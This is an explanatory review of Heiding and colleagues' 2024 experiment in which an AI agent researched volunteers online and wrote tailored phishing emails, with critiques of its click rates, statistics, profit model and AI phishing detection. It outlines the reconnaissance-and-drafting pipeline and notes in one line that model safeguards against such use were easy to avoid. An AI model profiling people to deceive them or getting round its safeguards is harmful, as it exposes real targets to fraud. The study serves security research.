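# Heiding and colleagues' 2024 study of automated AI spear phishing on human subjects

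## What did the study test, and how was it run?

In 2024, a team led by Fred Heiding, then at Harvard, and Simon Lermen tested whether AI agents could research a stranger on the web and write that person a deceptive email as effective as a human expert's. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026) reports that about 54% of recipients clicked the link in the AI-written emails, the same share as for the experts' emails, compared with 12% for a generic one.

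Phishing means sending deceptive messages to get someone to click a link, give up credentials or pay. Spear phishing tailors those messages to a particular person or small group. The study measured success only by click-through rate, the share of recipients who clicked the link in the email. Every link led to a survey, so nobody in the experiment typed in a password or lost money.

The two kinds of phishing differ mostly in the labor they take. Sending a generic message to another thousand people takes almost no extra work, but for a tailored one, somebody has to research the target and write something that fits, which is slow. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can in principle do both the research and the writing, and the study tested this on 101 volunteers.

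### Authors and publication

The final version lists six authors. Heiding led the project as a researcher at the Harvard Kennedy School. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's profile, *Dr Fred Heiding*, now lists him as executive director of Menlo Park Intelligence and a researcher at UC Berkeley. Lermen, described in a Manifund funding application as an independent AI safety researcher, worked with him on the design and software. Andrew Kao, also at the Kennedy School, contributed to the methodology and writing. Claudio Mayrink Verdun, of Harvard's engineering school, joined for the journal version. Bruce Schneier, a veteran writer on computer security at the Kennedy School, and Arun Vishwanath of the Avant Research Group helped conceive and supervise the work. The team wrote its expert email using rules from Vishwanath's book *The Weakest Link* (2022).

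Heiding and Lermen announced their plan before they published any results. In the abstract of their August 2024 talk at a security conference in Las Vegas (Security BSides Las Vegas, *Fred Heiding*, 2024), they promised a test on 200 participants and predicted that the automated emails would draw about as many clicks as the experts' emails while cutting the cost by up to 99%. This counts in the study's favor, because they did not come up with the hypothesis of similar click rates after seeing the data. It also means that the people who wrote the expert email expected the automated emails to match it.

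The preprint followed on 30 November 2024, with 101 participants instead of 200. The International Conference on Machine Learning lists the paper for 2025 under the preprint's title, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. The journal *Expert Systems with Applications* received its version in October 2025, accepted it on 3 February 2026 and put it online three days later. The four click rates are the same in all three versions. Although the journal article is dated 2026, the experiment used models from 2024.

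### The experiment before this one

The study follows up on a 2023 experiment in which Heiding, Schneier, Vishwanath and two researchers from MIT sent phishing emails to 112 participants. In that experiment, the AI did clearly worse than the experts. The team posted the result as a preprint in 2023, titled *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, and published the journal version the next year as *Devising and detecting phishing emails using large language models*.

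All four groups in that experiment received an email that used the coffee chain Starbucks as a lure. The control group got an existing scam message. The second group got an email that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, wrote from a one-sentence request. The authors wrote the third group's email by hand, following the V-Triad, Vishwanath's rules for making a message look credible and make sense to its recipient. The last group's email was produced using both GPT-4 and the V-Triad.

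| Email in the 2023 experiment | Click-through rate |
|---|---|
| Existing scam message | 19–28% |
| GPT-4 alone | 30–44% |
| Written by hand with the V-Triad | 69–79% |
| GPT-4 combined with the V-Triad | 43–81% |

The ranges appear to come from counting both with and without the people who showed no sign of reading their email. Of the 112 participants, 35 never answered the follow-up.

In Heiding and colleagues' earlier study, GPT-4 only wrote the emails. The team's information about recipients came from a sign-up questionnaire on hobbies, favorite brands and newsletters, and the answers varied so much that the team used one brand for everyone. Researching recipients was still manual work. The 2024 study demonstrates that this research can be automated, which the team had hoped to show next. They expected automation to lower the cost of spear phishing to that of ordinary phishing.

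Better models probably account for part of the AI's gain between the two experiments, but the results don't show how large a part. The authors treat the comparison as a measure of how much the models improved in a year. However, while the AI's click rate rose from 30–44% to 54%, the experts' rate fell from 69–79% to 54%, which is a reason to be careful with that reading. The lure and the amount of personalization had also changed, and in 2023 anyone who did not click received the same email again three days later, which gave each message a second chance.

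### Recruitment and consent

For the 2024 study, the team recruited participants through flyers on and around university campuses and messages to university mailing lists, offering a $5 Amazon gift card or a $5 donation to the Against Malaria Foundation. People who signed up gave their affiliation and main field. Just over a quarter worked or studied in computing and technology, and a quarter in the life sciences and health care. The rest were in the physical sciences, business, education and engineering. The team removed three duplicate sign-ups.

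The sign-up form described the study at length but called the messages "targeted marketing emails". It did not mention phishing or that the team would log clicks, because the researchers reasoned that people who had just agreed to be phished would read the next week's email unusually carefully. Even so, the volunteers knew to expect messages based on their answers, unlike ordinary targets.

An institutional review board, which vets research on human subjects, approved the study and agreed that the deception was necessary. Afterwards the team explained the deception to participants in full, including the tracking and the four groups. It also told them how their public information could expose them to attack and advised them on cleaning it up. According to Heiding and colleagues, nobody complained and several people wrote to thank them.

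### How the tool worked

A spreadsheet function randomly assigned the participants to four groups of about 25. For the two AI groups, an agent first gathered public information about each participant, a step called reconnaissance or open-source intelligence (OSINT). An agent is a language model that can use tools such as a search engine and choose its next step based on the results. This one, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, started from the details each participant had entered at sign-up. It then searched public material such as social media, personal websites and workplace pages until it had enough to compile a profile, usually after two to five sources.

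A second model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, turned the profile into an email, following a template of instructions that the authors wrote and have not published. They chose Claude because they judged its drafts the best in internal tests. They had too few participants to compare several models on real recipients. The safeguards that AI companies build into their models to prevent such use were easy to avoid.

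Each email carried a link unique to its recipient, so the tool could record who clicked it and when. Clicking the link opened a survey about why the recipient had clicked and whether anything had seemed suspicious. Recipients who did not click got the same questions about a week later.

### What each group received

The authors classify emails by how much they draw on knowledge of the recipient. A semi-personalized email uses the person's field or employer, while a hyper-personalized one uses their own projects, interests and contacts. The study compared hyper-personalized emails written by AI with semi-personalized emails written by people.

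To make the control email, the authors took real spam from their own inboxes and toned down the wording until ordinary email programs let it through. It addressed an unnamed researcher and advertised an eight-week workshop on research methods for $320, with a discount for early registration. It was slightly relevant to its audience, since everyone in the study had some tie to a university. Unlike the expert email, it included a request for money. The printed version gives the workshop's starting date as 1 February 2024, months before the November deadlines in the other emails. A low click rate for such a message is not surprising, and the authors had expected it to be below 5%.

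The expert email invited students of any background to apply as research assistants on interdisciplinary projects. It promised mentoring, linked to a list of projects and set a deadline of 15 November 2024. It was signed in the name of an invented academic at a lab in a well-known university. The researchers wrote it using the V-Triad and the psychologist Robert Cialdini's principles of influence, especially authority, through the sender's title, and scarcity, through the deadline and a hint that places were limited. In 11 of the 24 copies, a formatting mistake extended the link from the intended four words to the rest of the message.

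The AI tool wrote a new email for each recipient. The authors print a sample based on a profile of one of them. It opens by mentioning the recipient's recent paper on language models and phishing detection, proposes a collaboration on AI-enabled threats to companies, and gives a link and a deadline of 18 November 2024. The sample is a few sentences long, shorter and plainer than the expert email.

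The last group received emails from the same tool with a human in the loop, who could correct the AI's research or text before the email went out. Two of the authors discussed each case and intervened if the agent seemed to have profiled the wrong person or if a passage could be more credible or relevant. Most of their text edits changed only one or a few words, so this group's emails differed little from the fully automated ones, and the authors later pooled the two sets when they tested whether AI could detect them.

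In the results, "human expert" refers to one email sent to everybody in the group, while "AI" refers to about 25 different emails, each written for one recipient. No expert looked up any of the recipients. The authors did research four targets and write emails for them by hand, but only to measure how long it took. An expert who had spent half an hour on every recipient might well have done better than 54%. On the other hand, the single email had an unusually easy audience, since nearly any student or young researcher could use a research position, and the authors think it would fail on a more mixed group. The study therefore compares tailored AI emails with a good mass email written by experts. That is a sensible way to compare what an attacker could do with little time or money before and after AI, but it is weaker support for the claim that AI writes spear phishing as well as experts do.

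### What "fully automated" covers

Heiding and colleagues define a fully automated campaign as one in which AI models do everything without human intervention, from gathering information to writing the emails, sending them and adapting the campaign to the outcome. The study fits this definition in the middle steps. Once the tool had its list of participants, it researched them, emailed them and logged their clicks, and no one corrected the profiles or emails in the fully automated group.

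The researchers did a good deal of the work themselves. They built the tool, chose the models and wrote the instruction template, which they say took extensive testing. They also supplied the targets. The volunteers had given their affiliations and fields, and the researchers acknowledge that these details made it easy for the agent to find the right person even when the name was common. An attacker would need a similarly good list, but could plausibly get one for universities and many companies.

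The tool's ability to adapt is the least tested part. The conference abstract described a self-improving bot, and the journal article describes a feedback loop that can revise the tool's approach based on who clicked. But the article reports click rates without comparing earlier and later rounds, so they can show how well the tool's research and writing worked but not whether it improved.

### Why about 100 people

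The authors used a power calculation to choose their sample size. Statistical power is the probability that an experiment will detect a real difference. It depends on the number of participants, the size of the difference and how strict the test is. The authors assumed a large effect and calculated that they needed 100 to 125 participants for the usual 80% power at the usual 5% significance level.

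They do not print the arithmetic, but a textbook formula lands in the same place. For two proportions p₁ and p₂, statisticians often measure the effect as h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂, and by convention call an h of 0.8 large. The number of people needed in each group is then

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / h² = 2 × 7.84 / 0.64 ≈ 25,

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values that correspond to the 5% level and the 80% power. Four groups of 25 make 100.

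This is adequate for comparing the AI emails with generic phishing, but less so for comparing them with the experts' emails. Starting from the control rate of 12%, an h of 0.8 corresponds to a rate of about 47%, and the AI emails did better than that. Against the expert rate of 54%, an effect of that size means an AI rate below about 17% or above about 89%. Groups of 25 would miss any smaller difference more than one time in five, and would nearly always miss the smallest ones. The passage on power appears almost word for word in the 2023 paper, with the same range of 100 to 125. The team seems to have reused it from an experiment that looked for differences, although the later study's best-known result is that two groups performed the same.

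## What did the study find, and how much can 101 people show?

Three of the 26 people who received the control email clicked its link. The fully automated AI emails got 14 clicks from 26 people, the AI emails with a human in the loop got 14 from 25, and the expert email got 13 from 24. Heiding and colleagues publish percentages instead of counts, but they give them to one decimal place, and in groups of this size each percentage fits only one count. (Their text has the sizes of the two AI groups the wrong way round, which makes no difference to the results.)

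| Email | Clicked | Click-through rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 3 of 26 | 11.5% | 4–29% |
| Human expert | 13 of 24 | 54.2% | 35–72% |
| AI, fully automated | 14 of 26 | 53.8% | 35–71% |
| AI, human in the loop | 14 of 25 | 56.0% | 37–73% |

A confidence interval is the range of true click rates reasonably compatible with a result, given the number of people in the group. The intervals in the table use Wilson's method, which works better for small samples than the usual textbook formula. The authors used the same method for the error bars in the journal version.

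### AI against the generic email

The intervals for the AI and control emails do not overlap. The rates differ by 42 percentage points, with an interval of about 20 to 65. If the emails were equally effective, chance would produce a gap this wide only about once in 400 experiments. So 52 people are enough to show that the AI emails worked better than this control email with this kind of recipient.

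A sample of 101 people is too small to show how many times better the AI emails did than the control emails. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* describes the AI emails in its abstract as "350% better than the control group", which is easy to misread as 3.5 times the control rate. The control rate was 12% and the AI rate was 54%. The difference of 42 points is 350% of 12, so the AI rate was 4.5 times the control rate.

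That multiple also depends heavily on just three clicks on the control email. The exact counts give a ratio of 4.7, but one more control click would have made it 3.5, and one fewer would have made it 7. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.5 to 14. The abstract of the journal version omits the 350% figure.

### AI against the experts

The click rates for the AI and expert emails differ by about a third of a percentage point, with an uncertainty of about 28 points in either direction. The results are therefore consistent with a true AI rate well below or well above the experts'. Heiding and colleagues write that AI performed "on par" with human experts, but this can only mean that they detected no difference. They had little chance of detecting one, and their significance tests compare each email with the control, not AI with the experts.

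Pooling the two AI groups gives 28 clicks from 51 people, or 55%, but the margin of error on the difference from the expert group only shrinks to about 24 points, because the expert group still has just 24 people. To get the margin down to 10 points, the team would have needed roughly 190 people in each group.

The same goes for the benefit of a human in the loop. In their economic analysis, the authors call the fully automated emails "slightly less accurate" than the ones a human could correct. But 14 people clicked in each group, and the rates differ (54% and 56%) only because one group had one more member.

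Another problem with the expert figure is that 11 of the 24 copies of the email had an oversized link. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, but only five of the 13 (38%) who got the email as intended did. Heiding and colleagues compare the 72% they report for the faulty copies with the 54% for the whole expert group, which understates the gap because the whole group includes the faulty copies.

They suggest that the large link may have caught people's eye, or that an obvious slip may have made the message seem more human. Only one recipient mentioned the mistake. In the journal version, the authors correctly add that the difference is not statistically significant, since chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eight. But if the big link did attract extra clicks, the email the experts meant to send would have scored closer to 38%, and AI would have done better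 than the experts. The mistake makes the human benchmark even less certain, but it gives no reason to think the AI emails were worse than reported.

### Profiles and participants' reasons

The authors graded the 51 profiles that the AI agent compiled and judged 45 (88%) to be correct and sufficient for writing an email. Another four (8%) described the right person but contained little of use, and two (4%) described somebody else. This is probably the study's best evidence about automated research, since the result did not depend on how attractive an offer was. Accuracy might be lower elsewhere, because the agent started with the sign-up details and people at universities often have public pages listing their projects and publications.

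The team asked participants an open question about why they had or had not clicked, then sorted the answers by theme. About 40% of the answers in both AI groups mentioned personalization as a reason to trust the email, against about 20% in the expert group and none in the control group. One person wrote that the email included relevant information about their research. The AI and expert emails did equally well on presentation, which covered spelling, grammar and layout. The most common reason for suspicion was the sender, which is unsurprising because the team sent the emails from domains it had bought for the experiment.

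These answers fit the idea that tailoring builds trust, but they are weak evidence. As Heiding and colleagues acknowledge, they agreed on the categories through discussion instead of sorting the answers independently, so they cannot show that other researchers would have sorted them the same way. Each group had at most 26 people, so a difference of 20 percentage points is about five answers. People are also not very good at explaining their own clicks, and the survey asked directly whether anything had seemed suspicious. In the 2023 study, Heiding and colleagues noted that some participants might have looked at the sender's address only because of that question.

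In an appendix to the journal version, Heiding and colleagues note that many participants said an AI email "felt legitimate" without giving specific reasons. They treat this as a sign of subliminal manipulation of the kind that the EU's AI Act prohibits. But people often give short, vague answers in surveys, even about things that did not manipulate them.

### Was it AI, the tailoring or the offer?

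The AI emails differed from the control email in who wrote them, how closely they were tailored to the recipient and what they offered. Because all three changed at once, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

The expert email was one shared message, yet it did as well as the individually tailored emails. Going from 12% to 54% evidently required neither AI nor individual tailoring. The authors expect tailored emails to work better on people with a lot of public information about them. That prediction is plausible, but tailoring showed no measurable advantage on the people they tested.

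The expert email and the printed AI sample both offer research work to people who study or do research. The control email instead advertises a paid workshop, apparently one that was already over, and opens with a grammatical mistake, so a careful reader had little reason to click.

Heiding and colleagues defend the control email as realistic, and as a middle ground between random spam and a targeted attack. That is reasonable if the question is whether the AI emails beat the junk that people receive every day. The control may even have been harder to beat than ordinary junk, since they had softened its wording. But it is a poor baseline for measuring what AI adds. The control group should have received an equally attractive offer in a generic form. Another group could have received a single AI-written research offer, identical for everyone, to separate the effect of the writing from that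 of the tailoring.

The choice of offer can make a large difference by itself. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), ran ten simulated phishing campaigns on more than 19,500 employees of a large healthcare organization. According to Expert Insights' summary, *Phishing Training Falls Short*, the failure rate was 1.8% for a message about an Outlook password and 30.8% for one about vacation policy. The 2023 experiment also suggests that the offer matters, as its control email got a click rate of up to 28%, helped by a second sending. Against a control rate that high, the AI emails would have done about twice as well as the control instead of 4.5 times as well.

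### The volunteers

Everyone in the study had signed up to receive emails, and it is hard to say which way this biased the results. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), a later study that Heiding worked on, argues that volunteers who know they are in a study about emails may be more cautious than usual, which would make the measured rates too low. The same could be true here. But participants were also expecting messages based on their answers, so someone who had just entered "biomechanics" may have found an email about biomechanics research less odd than someone who hadn't signed up would.

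Random assignment solves part of the problem, because the groups remain comparable even if volunteering makes everybody a little more careful or a little more willing to click. The authors used this argument in 2023 about the sender's address, which was the same for all groups. The argument is weaker for the promise of relevant emails, which fitted the AI and expert emails better than an advertisement for a paid workshop and so may have helped those emails more.

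The sample also provides little evidence about other populations. Students and young researchers are often looking for positions, and one participant explained that they were job hunting and had the right background. An accountant or a retired person would need a different lure, and might have less material online for an agent to find. The authors recorded participants' fields but did not compare click rates between them, and the sample was too small for that comparison to be useful.

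Only 60 of the 101 participants showed any activity after signing up. The authors suggest in the preprint that some of the rest may not check their email regularly, in which case the real click rates would be higher. But the 60 are a poor basis for a corrected rate, because the authors counted people as active if they claimed their gift card or donation within a week or clicked the link. The group therefore includes everyone who clicked, but includes people who read the email and ignored it only if they also claimed their $5. Dividing the 44 clicks by 60, which gives 73%, would probably overstate the click rate.

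Suppose all 101 people had read their email on the first day. The 41 who neither clicked nor claimed the reward would still count as inactive, and dropping them would inflate the click rate. Some participants probably did miss the email, but there is no way to tell how many. The authors left the remark out of the journal version, and the rates per email sent are the ones to use. An attacker would also care about those rates, since some of the emails they send will never be read.

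### What a click means

As the researchers told participants in the debriefing, opening a link is an ordinary thing to do, and legitimate emails often contain useful links. An attacker usually needs the victim to do something more, such as enter a password, open a file or pay, and Heiding and colleagues leave those steps for future work.

Click rates are a limited way to compare emails, as well as to estimate harm. Two emails with the same click rate could lead to quite different losses. People who click a research offer expect a list of projects, and some would leave if asked to log in, whereas people who click through to a paid workshop have already accepted that they might have to pay. The 54% is best read as the share of people who took the first step, clicking the link.

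### Did AI improve that much in a year?

The authors present the study partly as a measure of progress since 2023. Their most striking evidence is a score for how much editing the AI's emails needed. In 2024, 71% needed no changes and another 25% needed only small changes in wording. In 2023, by their count, 25% needed no changes, and the other 75% had problems with credibility or relevance.

The 2023 figure comes from very few emails. In that study, Heiding and colleagues printed four emails written by GPT-4 alone, one sent to participants and three made for a test of phishing detection. The reported scores split 25%, 50% and 25%, as four emails would, so the 25% that needed no changes is probably a single email. The 2024 tool had a personal profile and more than 2,000 characters of instructions, while GPT-4 in 2023 had a one-sentence request, so some of the improvement must come from the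 researchers' own work on the tool.

The 2024 score is not very solid either, because it depends on when the authors did the grading. In the human-in-the-loop group, they edited the text of 12 of the 25 emails (48%) before sending them. The overall figure of 71% without changes means that, in hindsight, they would have liked to edit only about three of the 26 emails in the fully automated group. The same tool wrote both sets, so the authors apparently found much more to change when they could still change it. By the stricter standard they applied before sending, only about half of the emails were ready.

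The journal version also contains a clear error. In the discussion, the authors compare the 88% of profiles that were accurate in 2024 with a figure of 25% from 2023, but the 25% is the score for the text of the emails. The AI compiled no profiles in 2023, and the authors' table marks those entries as not applicable.

The click rates are better evidence of progress, but they have the same small-sample problem. Even starting from the lower 2023 figure of 30%, the AI's gain is 24 points with a margin of error of about 26, so it could be due to chance. AI also caught up with the experts partly because the experts' rate fell. The models very likely improved at least somewhat between the two experiments, but these numbers are a poor measure of how fast.

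In the preprint, the authors nevertheless extended the trend to 2025 with "a simple linear projection" and predicted that AI would soon outperform human experts. A straight line fits any two points, so the fit is no evidence of a linear trend. Starting from the lower 2023 figure, the line would reach 78% in 2025 and pass 100% in 2026. The journal version omits the chart, although the overview of its appendix still lists a projection for 2025.

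## How much cheaper does AI make phishing, and how well can AI detect it?

Two of the study's authors researched four targets and wrote each a tailored phishing email by hand, which took an average of about 34 minutes per target (23 minutes and 27 seconds for research and 10 minutes and 10 seconds for writing). In the human-in-the-loop group, where they only had to correct the AI's work, they spent 2 minutes and 41 seconds per email, or 92% less time. The fully automated emails took no human time once the tool was running, and Heiding and colleagues paid OpenAI and Anthropic about four cents for each.

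Four targets is a small sample, and the researchers timed their own work. They also tried to collect as much information as the tool typically did, although an expert might stop after finding one recent paper to mention. But none of this could explain the whole gap between half an hour and a few minutes.

The exact figure of 92% is less certain. The authors' profit table lists, without explanation, a longer correction time of 4 minutes and 24 seconds, which would make the saving 87%. The authors measured the 92% as human time saved on emails that people could correct, but the conclusion of the journal version describes it as a cut in costs for fully automated phishing.

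### From clicks to money

The experiment earned no money, so Heiding and colleagues estimated an attacker's profit by assuming that a fully automated email takes one minute of human time, a successful attack brings in $136, and between 0.6% and 7.9% of clicks lead to a payment.

The one minute is hard to reconcile with a process that supposedly needs no human time. It may come from the human-in-the-loop group, where checking an email that needed no changes took about a minute. The number matters a lot because Heiding and colleagues calculate profit per hour, and entering zero minutes would have meant dividing by zero.

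The $136 appears to come from American crime reports from 2021. According to Trusted Reviews' *These are the FBI's top online crimes*, people reported 323,972 cases of phishing and its phone and text-message variants to the FBI that year, with losses of $44.2 million. That is $136 per report, which Comparitech's *State of phishing* also gives as the average loss per victim. The average loss from a successful attack was probably higher, since people can report a phishing message without having lost anything. The figure is also out of date. Strozniak's (2026) *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* gives 191,561 complaints and $215 million in losses for 2025, or about $1,120 per complaint. Heiding and colleagues call their $136 deliberately conservative, and that seems right.

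The conversion rate, written q, is the probability that a click leads to money for the attacker. Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimates for phishing, so they used rates from marketing, where the term means the share of website visitors who buy something or sign up. Their low value of 0.6% is for real estate, and their high value of 7.9% is for food and beverages. They call the middle value of 2.35% a median, but their source, Saleh's *40 Most Important Conversion Rate Statistics for 2024*, gives it as an average.

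Data from phishing itself provide better evidence. *Sunrise to Sunset* (2020) reports that of 4.8 million people who visited phishing pages over one year, at least 7.42% entered their credentials and later suffered a fraudulent transaction. This is close to Heiding and colleagues' high value, so their high scenario may be the most realistic of the three. However, a small number of very successful campaigns accounted for 89% of the victims, and a research offer may convert visitors at a different rate than the pages in that sample.

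### The profit formula

The authors multiply the click rate by the conversion rate and the payoff, subtract the fixed cost of the email, divide by the time spent on it, and subtract the wage the attacker could have earned in an ordinary job:

profit per hour = (p × q × m − C) / t − w

Here p is the click rate, m the payoff, C the fixed cost per email, t the human time in hours and w the hourly wage. C is five cents for an AI email and one cent for the others.

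At the middle conversion rate, each fully automated email brings in an average of 0.538 × 0.0235 × $136 = $1.72, or $1.67 after the fixed cost. At one minute per email, the sender makes about $100 an hour. If the sender could otherwise earn the average American wage of $34.55 an hour, the net gain is about $66 an hour.

Both versions of the paper print the cost of an email as wt − C instead of wt + C, which would turn the fixed cost into a gain. The error does not affect the results, because using wt + C reproduces the published profits.

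For an attacker in a poorer country, the preprint used the average Russian wage of $5.47. The journal version used $2.25 instead, which the authors call the global average wage, although their source is about income or spending per person. The table combines results from both versions.

| Wage the attacker gives up | Conversion rate | Expert, profit per hour | AI, fully automated, profit per hour |
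|---|---|---|---|
| US, $34.55 | 0.6% | −$33.7 | −$11.2 |
| US, $34.55 | 2.35% | −$31.1 | $65.7 |
| US, $34.55 | 7.9% | −$22.9 | $309.6 |
| Russia, $5.47 (preprint) | 0.6% | −$4.6 | $17.9 |
| Russia, $5.47 (preprint) | 2.35% | −$2.0 | $94.8 |
| Russia, $5.47 (preprint) | 7.9% | $6.1 | $338.6 |
| Global, $2.25 (journal) | 0.6% | −$1.4 | $21.1 |
| Global, $2.25 (journal) | 2.35% | $1.2 | $98.0 |
| Global, $2.25 (journal) | 7.9% | $9.4 | $341.9 |

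The authors mark most of these profits as statistically significant, but for the automated emails the standard errors reflect only uncertainty in the click rate. A profit marked as significant could still be far off if the payoff or the conversion rate is wrong. The formula also omits the risk of getting caught and, as the authors point out, the time it takes to turn a click into money.

### "Up to 50 times"

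Heiding and colleagues say in the abstracts of both versions that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable. In an online summary of the study, they make a different claim, that AI cuts costs by up to 50 times. By their own figures, an expert email costs 13 to 28 times as much as an automated one, depending on the wage.

The authors do not show how they calculated the figure of 50. The closest ratio in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* is about 55, from $338.6 an hour for AI and $6.1 for experts. The same comparison in the journal version gives 36. The journal's ratio at the middle conversion rate is 82, but only because the experts earn almost nothing. The experts lose money in the other six rows of the table, so a ratio there would be meaningless.

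Before subtracting the wage, AI emails bring in roughly 30 times as much per hour as expert emails. Nearly all of this difference comes from the assumption that an AI email takes one minute and an expert email takes 30. If an AI email took two minutes, the ratio of 55 would fall to 27.

The advantage is also much smaller for a fixed list of targets. In the same scenario, the attacker using AI makes an average profit of $5.64 per target after costs and wages, compared with $3.07 for the expert. AI therefore less than doubles the profit from the same group of people. To earn 55 times as much per hour, the attacker has to find 30 times as many suitable people to phish.

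The authors count 30 minutes of work for every person in the expert group, but all 24 people in that group received the same email. The published profits therefore combine the click rate of a shared email with roughly the labor cost of individually researched ones. Spread over 24 recipients, half an hour comes to 75 seconds each, and the experts' profit in the preprint's best scenario rises from $6 to about $273 an hour. AI would then earn only about 1.2 times as much, and with 30 or more recipients the experts would come out ahead. (These are calculations from the published figures, not results the authors report.)

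Heiding and colleagues reply that experts would have to write separate emails for medical students, engineers, and other groups. This is a fair point, and it suggests that AI saves the most labor on mixed groups, where no single message suits more than a few people. In a company where everybody uses the same payroll system, one well-written email might work just as well as many tailored ones.

The control email has the same problem. The authors count 15 minutes of work per recipient and find that generic phishing is almost never profitable, but they only had to prepare this email once too. If those 15 minutes are spread over all 26 recipients, the control email would earn about $122 an hour in the preprint's best scenario, where the authors report a loss of $0.6.

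### How many targets it takes

An attacker who wants to use AI first has to build the tool. The authors estimate that this took them 260 hours (five hours a week for a year), or $16,120 at $62 an hour, the average wage of a machine learning engineer in the US. With the preprint's Russian wage, the attacker would recover this cost after about 2,860 targets at the high conversion rate, about 10,200 at the middle rate, and 54,000 at the low rate. These numbers are slightly lower with the journal version's lower wage.

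These break-even numbers are proportional to the development cost. The journal version says that doubling the cost would only modestly increase the number of targets needed, but it would double that number, from about 2,800 to 5,600. An attacker who reused existing software could break even much sooner.

Both versions of the study say that AI phishing becomes more profitable than manual phishing at around 5,000 targets, regardless of the conversion rate. However, the published figures put that point at about 6,200 targets with the preprint's wage and between 15,000 and 16,000 with the journal's lower wage. The authors should have raised their estimate when they lowered the wage, because cheaper labor makes manual phishing more competitive, but they left it at 5,000. All these figures assume that an expert spends half an hour on each target. If one expert email suited everybody, AI would never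 become more profitable, because the two kinds of email get almost the same click rate and AI would cost more.

### Can AI recognize phishing?

Heiding and colleagues also tested whether language models could detect such emails. They first showed five models 20 emails, five each of generic phishing, expert phishing, AI-written phishing and legitimate mail. The models caught more of the phishing when asked directly whether an email was suspicious than when asked what its intention was. With the direct question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified all 20 correctly. Mistral's model flagged many legitimate emails, so the researchers' statement that asking directly did not lead to more false alarms does not hold for every model.

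In a larger test, Heiding and colleagues had Claude and GPT-4o rate how suspicious 363 phishing emails and 18 legitimate ones were, on a scale from 0 to 100. They counted a score of 50 or more as a detection. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they published.

| Type of email | Number | Flagged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Flagged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI emails sent in the experiment | 51 | 51 | 8 |
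| AI emails to invented people | 250 | 250 | 46 |
| Expert phishing | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| Ordinary phishing | 53 | 43 | 37 |
| Legitimate | 18 | 0 | 2 |

Claude flagged 353 of the 363 phishing emails, or 97%, while GPT-4o flagged 96, or 26%. GPT-4o gave the emails that Claude wrote for invented people an average score of 24, barely above the 22 it gave legitimate mail. In 2024, then, AI's ability to detect this kind of phishing depended heavily on the model. Newer models have since replaced both, so these rates are a poor guide to how well current ones would do.

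All ten emails Claude missed were ordinary phishing, which the authors had expected to be easy to detect. They took these emails from public collections and one author's inbox. One collection dates from 2007 and mixes phishing with spam, so some of the missed emails may have been closer to unwanted advertising than phishing.

The test provides very little evidence about false alarms. Even with no false alarms in 18 legitimate emails, the true rate could be as high as 18%, by the same method the authors use for their click rates. Showing that the rate was below 1% would have required about 380 legitimate emails with no false alarms. Even a 1% rate would be a nuisance, because only about 1% of email is phishing, by the estimate the authors cite. A detector that caught all the phishing in 1,000 emails and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would flag about ten phishing emails and ten legitimate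 ones.

Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that the imbalance between phishing and legitimate emails limits what they can conclude about general email filtering. They say the legitimate emails are there mainly to measure false alarms, but there are far too few for that. Genuine invitations to join research projects would have been the most useful addition, since the AI emails in the experiment imitated those.

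The 97% detection rate also comes largely from emails written with one instruction template, which produced 301 of the 363 phishing emails. These were the 51 emails sent to participants and 250 addressed to invented people, 50 from each of five language models. They probably have a lot in common, so a model that recognizes one is likely to recognize the others. Other attackers would write different instructions, and the authors did not test emails designed to get past a detector. Claude also often based its suspicion on the sender's address, which would not look suspicious if the message came from a colleague's hacked account.

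### What screening costs

In the journal version, the authors estimate that screening 1,000 emails would cost $3.36 with GPT-5, $4.17 with Gemini 3 Pro and $8.94 with Claude Opus. At the low conversion rate, they calculate that screening saves more than it costs once phishing exceeds a threshold of between 0.69% and 2.56% of all email, depending on the model. Since the actual share is about 1%, they conclude that screening may already be worthwhile in some circumstances.

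These thresholds look too low. Under the study's formula, a phishing email causes a loss only if the recipient clicks and the click leads to a payment, but the formula gives the reported 1.12% for Claude Opus only if every recipient clicks. The threshold would be about 2.1% at the AI emails' click rate of 54%, and about 10% at the control email's 12%. At the high conversion rate, however, these fall to about 0.2% and 0.7%, so screening would still pay for itself.

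The analysis also combines 2025 prices with detection rates from 2024 models and leaves out the cost of false alarms. If an employee on the average American wage spends one minute recovering a legitimate email, that costs 58 cents, about as much as screening 64 emails with Claude Opus.

### Do attackers benefit first?

Heiding and colleagues expect AI to help attackers sooner than defenders. An attacker can start as soon as the tool works, while an organization has to adapt its systems and policies and win its users' trust. The authors add that attackers can quickly test and refine their emails, that the safeguards on AI models do little to stop them, and that AI could raise attackers' profits fiftyfold.

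The profit figure adds little to this case because it depends so heavily on the assumed minutes per email. The point about deployment is more convincing, but large email providers already filter their users' mail, so a better detector could reach many people without every organization acting. Heiding and colleagues also note that widespread screening would make phishing less profitable and might discourage some attackers, but they did not have the data to model this.

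Heiding and colleagues urge organizations to adopt AI detection now, calling it "ready and effective". That is premature because nobody knows the false-alarm rate. A company could measure the rate cheaply by running a detector alongside its existing filter before letting the detector block anything.

Heiding and colleagues also suggest using the research tool for defense. It could show people which of their public information helps attackers but is of little use to themselves, so that they can remove it. The study did not test whether this would protect anyone. Removing the information might not help much, since the shared expert email used none of it and got as many clicks as the tailored ones.

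## How was the result reported, and have larger experiments borne it out?

Security and technology outlets covered the preprint in January 2025. They mostly reported the click rates correctly but left out details readers would need to judge them. Malwarebytes' *AI-supported spear phishing fools more than 50% of targets* (2025) gave all four rates and made clear that they measured clicks, but omitted that only 101 people took part. The security company also doubted that criminals would find "the extra 2%" from human help worth their time, though that difference came from one group having one member fewer.

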